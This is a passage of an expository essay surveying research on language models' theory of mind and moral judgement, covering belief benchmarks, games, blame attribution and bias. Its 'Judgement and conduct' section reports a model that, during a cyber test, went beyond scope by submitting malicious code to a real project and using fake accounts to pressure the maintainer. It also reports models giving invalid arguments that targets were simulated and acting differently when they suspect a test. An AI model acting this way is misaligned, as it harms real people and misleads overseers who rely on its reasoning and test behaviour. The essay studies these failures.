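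You and colleagues turn this into a definition. They cut a question about *k* people into its successive beginnings (Amy; Amy on Ben; Amy on Ben on Carol) and find the latest event that settles each one. If *s*₁ to *s*ₖ are those events, the effective order is the number of different events among them:

*r* = |{*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ}| ≤ *k*

*r* is 1 when Ben is in the room and 2 when he is outside. In Hi-ToM, a well-known benchmark of nested-belief stories, only 3 of the 120 questions labelled fourth order had an effective order of four. High scores on such questions are weak evidence of how deeply a model can reason about other minds.

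For their own benchmark they wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer depends on a different event, and gave them to four recent models. When the models answered directly, without extended reasoning, these were the percentages they got right:

| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
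| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

Deciding a shoplifting case doesn't require fifth-order beliefs, so the second column matters more. Three of the four models got fewer than half of these questions right, although each question is only about what one person thinks another believes. Extended thinking helped a great deal, raising average fourth-order accuracy to 60.5% on the narrative version of the stories, compared with about 20% for direct answers across the whole set.

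People found the questions hard too. In a small pilot with three stories, human participants got 33.3% right overall and only 6.7% at the fourth order. The comparison favours the models, because participants could not reread the stories while answering, whereas a model has the full text in its input throughout. People who could reread the stories and had time to make notes would surely do better. Something like notes also helped the models. When You and colleagues had a model convert each story into a list of who saw what, and used an ordinary program to work out the nested beliefs from the list, accuracy with extended thinking rose to 83.2% at the fourth order and 85.8% at the fifth.

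*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google researchers, uses a game to test whether models act on what another player does and does not know. Two copies of a model are given different professions and the same four words, and they win if they pick the same word without communicating. For example, one is a surgeon and the other a carpenter, and the words are "scalpel", "plank", "saw" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "saw" is the natural choice because it suits both. If the surgeon knows the carpenter's profession but the carpenter doesn't know the surgeon's, both should pick "plank", because the carpenter has no reason to consider another word and the surgeon should realise this. If neither knows the other's profession, the professions don't help them match, and both should choose the everyday word, "time".

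The researchers ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, it did poorly unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. The other models, most of them small or medium-sized, typically chose the expected word in only 20–30% of the games where only one player knew the other's profession. When neither player knew, the great majority of failures came from players who chose the word for their own profession, as if their partner must know it too. Coplan's bank clerk, who imagines GH with a salary and a phone, makes a similar error. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have given it some advantage.

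### Seeing from where someone stands

Perspective-taking also includes working out what another person can see, such as whether a witness could see the knife or a driver could see the cyclist. The answer depends on where the person was and what was in the way. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 that accept images: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which answer directly, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

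Their Rotating Figure Task shows a room from above, with a human figure in it and a number or letter on the floor. The easier questions ask whether the figure can see the symbol. The harder ones ask what the symbol looks like from the figure's position. A 6, for example, looks like a 9 from the opposite side. The researchers turned the figure through the full circle. Adults answer the harder questions accurately, but take longer the further the figure's view is from their own.

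GPT-4o-mini mostly answered from the viewer's position rather than the figure's. It named the symbol correctly 82% of the time when the figure faced roughly the same way as the viewer, and 7% when it faced the opposite way. The reasoning models did best when the two views coincided or were exactly opposite, and worse at the angles between. Prunty and colleagues infer that these models apply a mirror rule, such as swapping left and right, and have no general way of rotating a scene. When a question depended on both how the symbol looked and where it was from the figure's position, o3's accuracy fell from 77% when the views were similar to 31% when they were opposite.

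In the Director Task, a director stands behind a set of shelves and asks for an object. Some compartments have closed backs, so the director cannot see what is in them. If he asks for the smallest star and the smallest one is in a closed compartment, he must mean another. Prunty and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on a version of this task. The best model, o3, chose correctly 97% of the time when no hidden object fitted the description, and 37% of the time when one did. A plain-text version produced the same pattern, so trouble interpreting images is not the main explanation. *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, the 2003 paper whose experiment they adapted, found that people make mistakes on the task too. Prunty and colleagues did not test people, and OpenAI has since replaced all four models, so we can learn little from the results about the current gap between people and machines.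 The results do show that a model can be excellent at stories about beliefs but fail to work out what a person can see, an ability those stories take for granted.

### Outguessing an opponent

In most of these tests, the model only answers questions about other people. The word game and the Director Task give it a partner to cooperate with. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, gave it opponents. They had 251 people and 2,099 model agents play two games for points. Each agent was one run of a model from one of four families, in versions available between August and October 2025: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's chat model and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The large number of agents adds less evidence than it seems to, because runs of the same model, unlike different people, behave very much alike.

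In the first game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while the employer chooses whether to inspect. The player does better by shirking when the employer doesn't inspect and by working when the employer does. People who played believed the employer was another person, but it was a program that adapts to what the player seems to expect.

The researchers could not observe anyone's reasoning, so they inferred it from the order of the choices. They modelled three strategies mathematically and calculated which best predicted each group's choices. A player without any beliefs about the employer repeats whatever has worked. A player with first-order beliefs notices that the employer has been inspecting often and expects another inspection. A player with second-order beliefs also considers their own effect on the employer: "I have shirked three times,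 so the employer now expects me to shirk and will inspect. I had better work." The second-order model has one number for how fast a player learns from the employer's moves and another for how much weight they give to their own influence on the employer. People with a higher second number switched more often and earned more, which suggests that it measures something real. The researchers also simulated new games with the best-predicting model to see whether it reproduced the observed behaviour.

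The second-order model best fitted the choices of both people and GPT-5, even though the prompt didn't tell GPT-5 to think about the employer. On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned an average of 0.545 per round and GPT-5 earned 0.533. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.371, but this rose to 0.556 when the prompt asked it to predict the employer's move before each choice, and its choices then fitted the second-order model too.

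With the new prompt, GPT-4.1's predictions were right more often than chance, DeepSeek's were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse. Yet DeepSeek and Gemini both earned more with the prompt than without it. Without it, DeepSeek had chosen to work in only 1.4% of rounds, so part of the benefit probably came from breaking a rigid habit rather than from predicting the employer well. The second-order model also doesn't match GPT-5 perfectly, since in simulated games it switched between working and shirking less often than GPT-5 did.

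The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with neutral letters replacing the names of the three moves so that models could not rely on patterns from their training text. Players faced programs at three levels. The simplest does not model the player, the next tries to predict the player's move, and the most sophisticated assumes the player is trying to predict its move. The winning approach is to reason exactly one step further than the opponent.

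Here GPT-5 beat people by about 1.6 standard deviations. GPT-5 scored better as opponents became more sophisticated, while people scored slightly worse. DeepSeek earned less than people, and its results fell much more as opponents became more sophisticated. The researchers used each player's choices to estimate what level of sophistication the player attributed to the opponent. GPT-5 settled on the right level against all three programs, while people adapted fully only to the simplest. Among individual players, the link between adapting correctly and scoring well was too weak to be statistically reliable, so correct adaptation may not fully explain GPT-5's lead.

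The conditions also favoured the models. People had three seconds for each choice and had to remember earlier rounds, while GPT-5 could reason at length with the history of the game in its prompt. Each person also faced all three opponents in turn, while each model agent faced only one. The opponents were programs without minds, and GPT-5 was better than people at working out the rules behind their moves. That skill is useful for predicting a stubborn negotiator but perhaps less so for understanding a frightened witness.

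Outguessing someone also doesn't show that you care about them. A poker player who sees through a bluff wins the other player's money, and a confidence trickster would do well at both games. The same skill can be used honestly or dishonestly. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested models on tasks in which they had to make someone believe something through actions instead of talk. All the models, like people, did better when the belief was true than when it was false. The researchers call this encouraging for safety, but it may only mean that deceiving people is harder than informing them, whatever one's motives.

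### A causal model of minds

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that most of these tests measure the wrong thing. They take a theory of mind to be an actual theory, a set of principles about how beliefs and desires cause actions. Someone with such a theory can predict what a person will do from what they want and believe, and can also work out what they want or believe from what they did. A judge mostly reasons from the act back to the state of mind.

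Muchovej and colleagues set three requirements for a model's theory of mind. It should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way. It should be abstract, giving matching answers in situations with the same structure. And it should be consistent, so that its predictions and explanations fit together. The theory did not have to resemble a human one, so a model could pass with odd ideas about people as long as it applied them steadily.

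The researchers began by asking GPT-4o to predict which of two containers a character named Jason would open. Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason likes at least one of the fruits and has beliefs about the contents, which may be wrong. The researchers tested all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and recorded the probability GPT-4o gave to each answer.

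Since Jason cannot see inside the containers, only his beliefs and desires should matter, which leaves 27 cases. In 23 of them he should open the box, because it is closer. He should cross the room only when he expects to find nothing but a fruit he dislikes in the box and something he likes in the basket. A model that always answered "box" would therefore be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o did better. Its answers agreed more closely with a rule that combined beliefs, desires and distance than with any simpler rule, so it seemed to meet the requirement of coherence.

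The researchers then posed the same problem with films at a festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is action, romance or a mixture, and Jason has beliefs about their genres. Every case with fruit has an exact counterpart with films, so if GPT-4o applied one theory to both, its answers in the two settings should have had a correlation near 1. The correlation was 0.48 for predictions of what Jason would do, 0.78 for inferences about what he believed, and 0.18, close to no relationship, for inferences about what he wanted.

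The two worlds arguably differ in more than their surface details. Walking fifty steps takes less than a minute, while waiting for the later film takes an hour and a half. A sensible person might cross a room for a preferred fruit but settle for a mediocre film rather than wait, so people might reasonably draw different conclusions about Jason's tastes in the two settings. Muchovej and colleagues did not report how people's answers correlate across the two worlds, so it is unknown how far 0.48 falls below the human level.

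Their test of consistency avoids this objection because it stays within one world. It uses Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a mental state given an action is proportional to the probability of the action given that state, times the probability of the state beforehand. Suppose a model predicts that Jason, expecting only oranges in the box, will cross the room 90% of the time if he dislikes oranges and 5% of the time if he likes them. If the two tastes were equally likely at the start and Jason crosses the room, the model should put the odds that he dislikes oranges at 90 to 5, or 18 to 1. The researchers used this rule to derive the expected inferences from GPT-4o's own predictions and compared them with the inferences it made when asked directly. The two sets of inferences did not match well in either world.

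They also tried a more lenient test, which many different answers could pass. They took the belief or desire that GPT-4o inferred from an action, put it back into the original question, and checked whether GPT-4o would now predict that action. Too often it did not. For example, GPT-4o might say that Jason crossed the room because of a certain desire, but then predict that someone with that desire would stay at the box. Of the three results, this is the most damaging for anyone who would use such a model to reason about *mens rea*, because a finding of intent also explains an action by the person's state of mind.

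It is unclear whether newer models would fail in the same way. Muchovej and colleagues ran the test in November 2024 on a version of GPT-4o from May of that year. They expected other models to do similarly, but tested no others. Current models may do better. The researchers read GPT-4o's answer from its next-word probabilities, which gave it no chance to reason first, and a study by You and colleagues found that reasoning roughly tripled accuracy on fourth-order beliefs. GPT-5 also succeeded in two quite different games, which suggests that its skill transfers. But neither of those studies had a model infer a desire from an action and then checked that inference against the model's own predictions, so the test would still need to be repeated on newer models.

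### Belief tracking inside the models

All the evidence so far comes from answers and choices. Researchers can also examine the internal activity of an open model, one whose parameters anyone can download. As a model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula used to predict one fact from these activations. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers find the weights from examples with known answers. They can use probes to look for a character's belief or an emotion.

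Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes on small open models while the models read false-belief stories. The probes could predict whether a statement was true from the point of view of a reader who knows everything, and also whether it was true from the character's. So the models carried separate information about the two. A successful probe does not prove that a model uses this information. Zhu and colleagues therefore also steered the models by adding a multiple of a chosen direction to their activations. This markedly changed performance on the belief questions, which is much better evidence that the models were relying on the information.

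*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, by Prakash and colleagues, traces how a larger open model, a version of Llama 3 from 2024, answers questions about characters' beliefs in simple stories. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. As the model processes the story, it gives each character, container and drink a kind of tag that marks its order, and stores the tags of things that belong together in the same place. When asked what Bob believes is in the bottle, the model uses the tags for Bob and the bottle to find the matching tag for the drink, then looks back to the word "beer". If the story mentions that Carla could see Bob, another tag links the two, and the model can retrieve what Bob did when the question is about Carla.

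You et al. found similar retrieval in two newer open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. They prevented each model from drawing on one paragraph of a story at a time and measured how much the probability of its answer fell. When the model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that settled the question cut the answer's probability by a factor of more than 100,000. Hiding paragraphs that settled only part of the chain had much less effect.

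These findings are strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim that models only match patterns, which is that they recognise a familiar plot and repeat its usual ending. A model that did this would not depend so strongly on one particular paragraph of a new story. Models could still be matching patterns in a subtler way, since they learned the procedure of looking up who saw what from patterns in text, and it may work only for stories of a familiar form. The procedure also covers just one part of a theory of mind. The stories in these experiments are about where things are and what is in them, and finding the right event in a story does not explain why someone wanted to hide a flower. GPT-4o's inferences in the world of boxes and films were much steadier for beliefs than for desires. This is what one would expect from a system with a good lookup procedure for beliefs and nothing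 comparable for motives, although nobody has examined GPT-4o's internal activity to check.

When the lookup fails, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 often give the correct answer to a shorter question contained in the one they were asked. At the fourth order, such answers made up 75% of Gemma's errors and half of Qwen3's. In most of these cases, the paragraph that most influenced the model was the one that settled the shorter question. When the question involved only two people, most errors gave the second person's own belief. Asked what a robber thought the cashier believed about his gun, a model making this error would report what the cashier actually believed, and a reader who did not check the file would have no reason to doubt it.

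## Can they judge fairly what a person did?

A judge who has worked out what a defendant believed still has to take that belief into account when judging what the defendant did. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether language models use what they infer about people's beliefs in this way, using 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday life. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps. Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier.

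Each story comes with three questions. In Mary's story, they ask whether she is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The first question tests explicit theory of mind, the ability to recognise what someone believes. The other two test applied theory of mind, the ability to use that belief to predict or judge what the person does.

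The third question is a small case of judging a person by what they knew. Paying for mouldy crisps would be strange if the buyer had seen the mould, but it is sensible if the can is still sealed. GH's unread letters call for the same kind of judgement.

### The SimpleToM scores

Language models wrote the stories, which cover ten kinds of situation, such as second-hand goods with hidden faults and misconduct that nobody witnessed. Gu and colleagues kept a story only if three human checkers all approved it. These are the percentages that some of the 21 models got right:

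| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. All six models nearly always answered correctly that the character didn't know. On the third question, four of them scored below 50%, which points to a systematic error. They seem to have blamed the character because of a fact that only the reader knew.

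Another story shows how this happens. Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the box towards the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. When the researchers prompted it to think step by step, it gave the same answer, on the grounds that the neighbour would risk a bite by helping to carry the box. Its reasoning included the assumption that the neighbour knew or suspected what was inside.

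Newer models did not always score higher. OpenAI's o1 scored only 32.5% on the third question, well below o1-preview, the early version it replaced. Models also predicted behaviour much better in stories about health products than in most others. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than models do.

The third question is limited as a test of fairness because every character in the stories is ignorant. The right answer is always that the act was reasonable, so a model that approved of everything would get full marks. The scores therefore measure how harshly a model treats people who didn't know, but not how well it distinguishes them from people who did. De Haan and colleagues reported the reverse error, in which reasoning models attributed false beliefs to people who knew the truth. A fair test of judgement would include a second version of Mary's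 story in which she had opened the can.

### Beliefs that models recognise but do not use

Gu and colleagues tried reminding each model what the character knew by including the model's own answer to the first question in the prompt for the other two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the third question rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o's rose only to 42.2% and Llama 3.1 405B's to 25.8%, and both still condemned most of the characters immediately after a statement that the characters didn't know the relevant facts. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference.

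*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) sets out two hypotheses about the gap. One is that models lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to a behaviour. The other is that they have the relevant social knowledge but don't apply it consistently in ordinary use. Fixing the first problem would require better models, while fixing the second might require only better prompts.

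The researchers tested three small open models. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, recognised 99.4% of the mental states but predicted only 28.9% of the behaviours. With a reminder of the mental state, it predicted 63.2%. The researchers also tried test-time training, which briefly trains the model just before each question. They add a small set of extra parameters, adjust these in a few steps so that the model correctly answers a similar question, and reset them before the next test question. This raised the score to only 37.1% by itself, and to 69.7% with the reminder. Putting the similar question and its answer in the prompt, without any training, gave 66.0%.

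For predicting behaviour, these results favour the second hypothesis. A reminder of what the model already recognises could hardly supply a missing ability. Improvement after an answered example is weaker evidence, because the example gives the model new information.

The answered examples that helped Llama predict behaviour made it worse at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable, lowering its score from 26.2% to 14.0%. GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 3.1% to 42.2% on those questions when its prompt included answered examples from other kinds of situation, but that is still below chance. Saxena and colleagues leave the first hypothesis open, and it may well be right about judgement.

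The exact figures depend on how researchers ask the questions and interpret the answers. In the earlier SimpleToM results, the same Llama model recognised 88.1% of the mental states and predicted 38.5% of the behaviours.

Results from small models may not apply to the leading ones, but GPT-5, the newest model in the SimpleToM results, had the same gap. The gap probably doesn't come from trouble disregarding information that a character lacks. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 had information about where an object really was but put almost all its probability on the place where a mistaken character would look.

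Leading models can also predict behaviour in much more complex settings. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT play simulated nuclear crises and predict each other's next move on an escalation ladder, where strategic nuclear war counts as 1,000 points. Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The models were often accurate but sometimes badly wrong at the most important moments. Nobody asked them whether a move was reasonable given what the player knew, so the experiment does not show that newer models have overcome GPT-5's difficulty with Mary.

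### Intention, coercion and negligence

Blame depends on more than ignorance. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models scenarios that varied five factors drawn from psychological theories of blame: whether the person acted deliberately, whether they acted freely, whether they knew or should have foreseen the outcome, whether they could have prevented it, and whether they had a duty to.

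In one scenario, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader does know, and orders a soldier, who also knows, to hit that building. The workers are injured. How much blame does each person deserve: none, low, medium or high? Most people would presumably blame the platoon leader most, since he was the only one who both knew about the workers and was free to choose the other building.

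Two psychology experts answered the questions, and the researchers kept the 7,639 on which both gave the same answer. Grok-4.3, the model that agreed with them most, chose the same level 58% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Borderline cases can't explain much of the remaining disagreement, because the experts agreed on every question kept. But two experts are a narrow human standard, and the models might agree more or less closely with the general public.

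Most models matched the experts' exact level more often for responsibility than for blame, which also depends on excuses. But they were better at ranking people by blame than by responsibility. A court needs to get both the ranking and the level right. In *Woodson*, the ranking was wrong because the man who had waited in the car received a harsher sentence than one who had gone into the shop. A court can also rank two robbers correctly but punish both far too severely.

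Yu and colleagues also used linear probes to examine five small open models. Whether an act was deliberate and whether the person had a duty were the easiest factors to read from the models' activity, with accuracy approaching 90% in the better models. When the researchers strengthened or weakened these two signals, all five models assigned more or less blame, as psychological theory predicts. The signals for freedom and foreknowledge had less consistent effects, and the signal for being able to prevent the harm had the least consistent. These three factors correspond to standard excuses (coercion, ignorance and helplessness), so a model that handles them poorly may be unfair mainly to people who have such an excuse. Whether this also applies to leading models is unknown, since outsiders cannot run these tests on closed models.

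The experiment can't show whether models distinguish recklessness from negligence, although the law often punishes them very differently. A reckless driver knows that overtaking on a bend may kill someone and does it anyway. A negligent driver hasn't noticed the bend but should have. Yu and colleagues count both "knew" and "should have foreseen" as foreknowledge, so the two drivers would get the same label.

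*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) deals with negligence directly. American law students learn a test called the Hand Formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

If a £100 handrail would remove a 1% chance of a £20,000 injury, the expected loss is £200, and a landlord who doesn't install it is negligent. In earlier research, ordinary people's judgements depended much more on whether other landlords install handrails than on this calculation. The models' judgements followed the same pattern. Legal textbooks treat common practice only as evidence of what is reasonable, so the models' judgements matched the public's view rather than legal doctrine. This would help a lawyer predict a jury's reaction, but it could mislead someone who asks what the law requires.

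People also assign more blame when something unrelated has made them angry, though less so if they expect to have to justify their decision. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered models towards anger before they judged cases of negligent or wrongful harm, such as a workplace accident or a medical error. When the models reasoned before answering, anger tended to increase the blame and punishment they recommended, as it does in people. Without reasoning, the effect was weaker in some models and reversed in others, so reasoning seems to have made the models' judgements more like those of angry people.

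### The right verdict for the wrong reasons

A model may reach the same judgement as people but explain the person's behaviour quite differently. In Wu and Dreher (2026), *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, five models and two groups of people assessed a doctor who learns of fraudulent billing. The doctor either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The raters scored the doctor's moral character and four possible motives on six-point scales. The hostile motive was a wish to harm a colleague. This is how much the average ratings changed when the doctor spoke up instead of staying silent:

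| Rating | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 |

DeepSeek-V3's character ratings matched people's almost exactly, but the models' ratings of motives differed from people's. People thought a doctor who spoke up was more hostile than one who didn't, and no keener to help others. All five models rated the doctor who spoke up as keener to help, and none gave as large an increase in hostility as people did. People who thought the doctor was hostile also rated the doctor's character lower, and this link was weaker in four of the five models.

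None of this proves the models were wrong. The doctor is fictional and has no real motives, so people may have been too cynical. The models' ratings also bunched near the top of the scale, which can distort the links between them. Still, the difference would matter in a real dispute. A tribunal deciding how far to trust a whistleblower needs to consider whether he has a grudge, and a model whose answers tend to favour noble motives may not mention that possibility.

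Wu and Dreher therefore propose that researchers check whether a model's ratings of motives and character fit together, and change with the situation, as people's do. Average agreement with people can hide differences in how a model judges particular cases. One small Llama model's character ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 across the four versions of the story, yet it gave almost the same rating to a doctor who stayed silent (4.09) and one who went to the newspapers (4.08).

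They also cite evidence that readers find models' moral advice highly virtuous. This is weak evidence of competence, because advice that gives everyone the benefit of the doubt may sound virtuous even when it misreads the people involved. It is better to have specialists examine the reasoning, as Kilov and colleagues did in 2025 when they compared models with philosophers by hand, but this is slow.

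### Marking the reasoning

*MOREBENCH* (2025) does this on a larger scale, using marking schemes that 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote for 1,000 dilemmas. Some dilemmas come from everyday life, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show they care. Others concern an AI system that has to act alone, such as a research agent that could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

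Each scheme has at least 20 criteria, with weights from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential. A criterion might be that the answer identifies everyone affected, explains how competing considerations affect each other, or avoids recommending anything illegal. Another language model then checks which criteria the reasoning meets. Perfect reasoning would score 100, and reasoning that met only the negative criteria would score 0.

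No criterion is supposed to reward one verdict over the other. To test this, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two groups of essays scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55. These results also give some idea of what a good score is, since careful experts fell far short of full marks.

On average, fourteen models from 2025 met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful recommendations but only 48% of those for weighing considerations against each other. Skill in mathematics, coding and general knowledge hardly predicted the overall scores. A model that recommends nothing harmful may still fail to weigh a defendant's duress against the victim's injury, and a sentencing judge's work is mostly weighing of this kind.

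These scores partly measure how much a model writes down, so a judge who considered everything but wrote little would score badly. In several model families the smallest model scored highest, probably because it spelled out more steps, and this pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers corrected for length. For some commercial models, they could only mark summaries of the reasoning.

A smaller set of 150 dilemmas specifies which moral theory the models should use. They met about 65% of the criteria for theories based on rules or consequences, and 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics, which is based on what a person of good character would do. Models differed widely on virtue ethics, the kind of reasoning closest to judging character, with scores from 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 75% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

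### Contradictions

Good reasoning in one case is of limited value if the model contradicts it in the next. *Incoherent by Design* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested three small open models on three versions of the same moral question. The four scenarios included an employee who repeatedly broke the rules but shows real remorse, and a woman with dementia who keeps asking where her dead husband is. The researchers worded each question to suit one of three moral theories and compared only answers within the same theory.

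To find contradictions, Gemini-based programs and human annotators translated each answer into modal logic, which has symbols for what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Suppose one answer says that the manager must dismiss the employee and another says that the manager may keep him on. With *D* for dismissing him, the first becomes O*D* (*D* is obligatory) and the second P¬*D* (not doing *D* is permitted). The two cannot both be true. Such conflicts are easier to find in this notation than in long, polite answers.

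The contradiction rate of up to 78% in the abstract comes from a single scenario under a single theory. Each model gave three answers, which make three pairs, so 78% is seven pairs out of nine. The average rate was 25% for questions about rules and duties and 22% for questions about consequences.

Some of these contradictions are also doubtful. In the dementia scenario, Nokhiz and colleagues ask in one question whether it is right to lie to the woman in breach of the duty to be truthful, and in another whether it is right to tell her the truth out of rigid adherence to a rule. In their worked example, Llama's first answer was that it depends on motives and consequences, and its second was that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. They treat this as a conflict because the first answer describes a basis for the decision while the second states an obligation. Most readers would see two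 vague answers that are easy to reconcile. The method is promising, but it needs more questions, pairs that differ only in wording, and a comparison with humans.

A simpler approach is to change one detail that shouldn't matter. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) had four models decide whether the narrator of a personal dispute was in the wrong, and changed the sex of the narrator or the other person. All four blamed the narrator less if she was a woman. They blamed the narrator more if the other person was a woman, which multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by 2.7 to 9.2, with the highest figure for GPT-5 mini. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 would raise a 10% chance of a guilty verdict to about 50%.

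This inconsistency is a serious problem for anyone who wants equal treatment. The magistrates in Harris County differed from each other, so a defendant could at least hope for a different one. If every court relied on the same model, every defendant would face the same bias.

### Judgement and conduct

In most of these tests, models judge other people. But models increasingly act as agents themselves, and their actions may not match their judgements. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

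According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

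During the run, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters invented for the exercise. If it had good reason to believe they were invented, it would have an excuse similar to Mary's. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that excuse. The researchers replayed the run in a simulation without internet access, starting just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model relies on a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was on the real internet. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

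After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every sampled run. Even when an added section told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A lack of evidence therefore cannot explain the attacks. Additional evidence changed the model's answers long before it changed its actions. This resembles the SimpleToM gap, and here too an explicit reminder helped most, though not every time.

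Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. Anthropic's own replays suggest a larger difference between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in between 0 and 13%.

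The models' written reasoning gives some clues to how this happens. When a model attacked, it explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11–57% of runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also made many bad arguments. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, as one would expect if the models were looking for permission to attack. A supervisor who reads such reasoning to check on a model could easily believe it.

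The researchers suggest that training may shape a model's answers to direct questions more reliably than its behaviour on long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this because they lacked details of the training. Whatever the cause, a bank that plans to let an AI agent handle debts can learn how it will treat someone like GH only by watching it handle such cases, not by asking it whether she deserves to be pursued.

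Even that can mislead, because a model may act differently when it suspects a test. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this comparison because it too often suspected, correctly, that the replays were simulations. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in any of the replays. After reading its reasoning, the researchers think this is partly because it more often noted that someone might be testing its alignment, so its restraint may be weak evidence of what it would do when it does not suspect a test.

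## Are AI replies compassionate, and does compassion need feeling?

Language models also answer people who are grieving, frightened or ashamed. Nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to surveys cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Psychologists have compared AI replies with human ones, mostly by asking readers how empathetic or compassionate each reply is, and the AI replies usually score higher. These scores measure how a reply reads, and a writer can word a reply well without understanding the person in distress. A reader who is not that person may not notice the lack of understanding.

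### Crisis volunteers and doctors

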